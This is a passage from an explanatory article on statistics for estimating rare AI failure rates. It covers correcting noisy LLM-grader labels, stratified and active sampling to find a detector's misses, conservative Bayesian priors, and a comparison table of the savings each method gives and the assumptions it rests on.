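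How much this saves depends on the grader's errors. The table applies a variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) to four invented graders, each with 100,000 AI labels and 1,000 human ones.

| Cases that are unsafe | Safe cases the grader flags | Unsafe cases the grader misses | Human labels needed for the same precision without a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
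| 30% | 5% | 5% | 4,100 |
| 1% | 1% | 20% | 820 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 3,200 |
| 1% | 0% | 50% | 2,000 |

With the second grader, correcting the AI labels is worse than ignoring them. The grader is wrong on 1.2% of cases and only 1% are unsafe, so estimating its errors is harder than estimating the unsafe share directly. Giving the AI labels less than full weight helps somewhat, but even at the best weight, the 1,000 human labels are only as informative as about 1,500 would be without the grader. For rare events, a grader needs an error rate well below the prevalence to save much human labeling.

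The last grader is right on 99.5% of cases, but all its errors are missed unsafe cases. If people label only 200 cases, there is a 37% chance that none of the grader's errors are among them. The correction is then zero, and the tester reports that 0.5% of cases are unsafe, plus or minus 0.04 percentage points, when the true figure is 1%. The fog example had the same problem, except that the blind spot was in the proposal.

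A shared blind spot is even more harmful when the tester is estimating a detector's false-negative rate. If the detector misses 5% of unsafe cases and the AI grader labels exactly those cases safe, the estimated false-negative rate is zero. The tester can find the misses only by having humans label cases the detector didn't flag.

Testers can also choose which cases people label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) narrows its confidence intervals by allocating human labels to the types of response where they help most. The same idea applies to cases where a detector raises no alarm. Suppose a million such clips contain 50 missed unsafe events, and 40 of these are among the 10,000 clips with scores closest to the alarm threshold. The tester labels all 10,000 and a random tenth of the rest, 109,000 clips in total, and counts each miss in the random tenth as ten. The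 estimated number of misses then has a standard error of about 9.5. Sampling at random from all million clips would take about 357,000 labels for the same precision.

In stratified sampling, the tester groups cases by the detector's score, labels a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. In active sampling, a program uses the labels so far to choose which case to label next, and the tester weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Both methods give unbiased estimates even if the score is poor, as long as every case has some chance of selection. If the program never selects cases that the detector considers clearly safe, the tester cannot find the unsafe cases among them, which are the detector's most confident mistakes.

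### Prior beliefs about the failure rate

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a system before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad used for software, starts from a partial belief and uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

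Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and is already 80% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000, and the remaining 20% just above one in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are as hard to observe as possible. After n tests without failure, the confidence in the claim is

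0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 1,731 tests, compared with 2,995 for the ordinary failure-free test. The number depends heavily on the first belief.

| Prior confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The obvious objection is that the prior now provides most of the support for the claim, and all of it in the last row. Establishing classical 80% confidence in a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 16,000 failure-free tests, far more than the 1,264 tests that the prior belief saved. If an assessor who claims 80% confidence should have claimed only 50%, the confidence after 1,731 tests is 83% instead of 95%.

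The prior also has to be about a stricter limit than the one in the claim. If the claim is that the rate is below one in 1,000, and the assessor starts out 80% confident of only that, the least favourable prior puts all its weight right next to the limit, on either side. Failure-free tests can't distinguish a rate just below the limit from one just above it, so the confidence stays at 80% however many tests are run.

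Even so, this approach has advantages over informally judging a system "probably fine", because the belief is explicit and other people can dispute it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test distance for autonomous vehicles to a feasible level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy of gathering the evidence in stages, in which a small early deployment limits the risk and safe operation then supports a larger one.

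*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated, observing some failures can allow confidence in a limit to keep growing towards certainty. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes might come from near-copies of a single easy test, whereas a few failures show that the tests differ.

### Savings and assumptions compared

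The savings below come from different experiments and worked examples, so they show rough sizes and not a ranking.

| Method | Saving | Main assumption | Can the tester check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 10- to 20-fold for Angell and colleagues; 500-fold in the cut-in example | The proposal covers every important kind of failure, and natural frequencies are known | Frequencies yes; unknown kinds of failure only by ordinary sampling |
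| Multilevel splitting | 3,000-fold in an idealised example | Failures develop from milder cases that the score recognises | Only for failures already seen |
| Tail extrapolation | Forecasts for 10 to 900 times as many queries, with an average error of about 50-fold, for Jones and colleagues | The line stays straight, and the test includes the riskiest kinds of query | Only with a larger test |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 65,536 runs instead of 4.3 billion, but much less accurate, for Wu and Hilton | Two parts of the activations are independent | In common cases, but not in the extremes that matter |
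| Prediction-powered inference | From a slight loss to fourfold in the examples | Human labels are correct, cover a random sample and include enough of the grader's errors | Mostly yes |
| Stratified or active sampling | About threefold in the example | Every case has a known chance of selection | Yes, because the tester sets it |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 42% fewer tests in the example | The prior belief is justified | Hardly, except against a long record of similar systems |

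A tester can guard against missing a kind of failure by adding an ordinary random sample. In the fog example, 10,000 ordinary runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one fog crash. With the 1,900 weighted runs, the total would be 11,900, still far fewer than the 250,000 ordinary runs needed for a precise estimate. But by the 3/ε rule, 10,000 runs will reliably include only kinds of failure that occur at least three times in 10,000 runs on average, so the tester must still assume that the weighted runs haven't missed any rarer kind.
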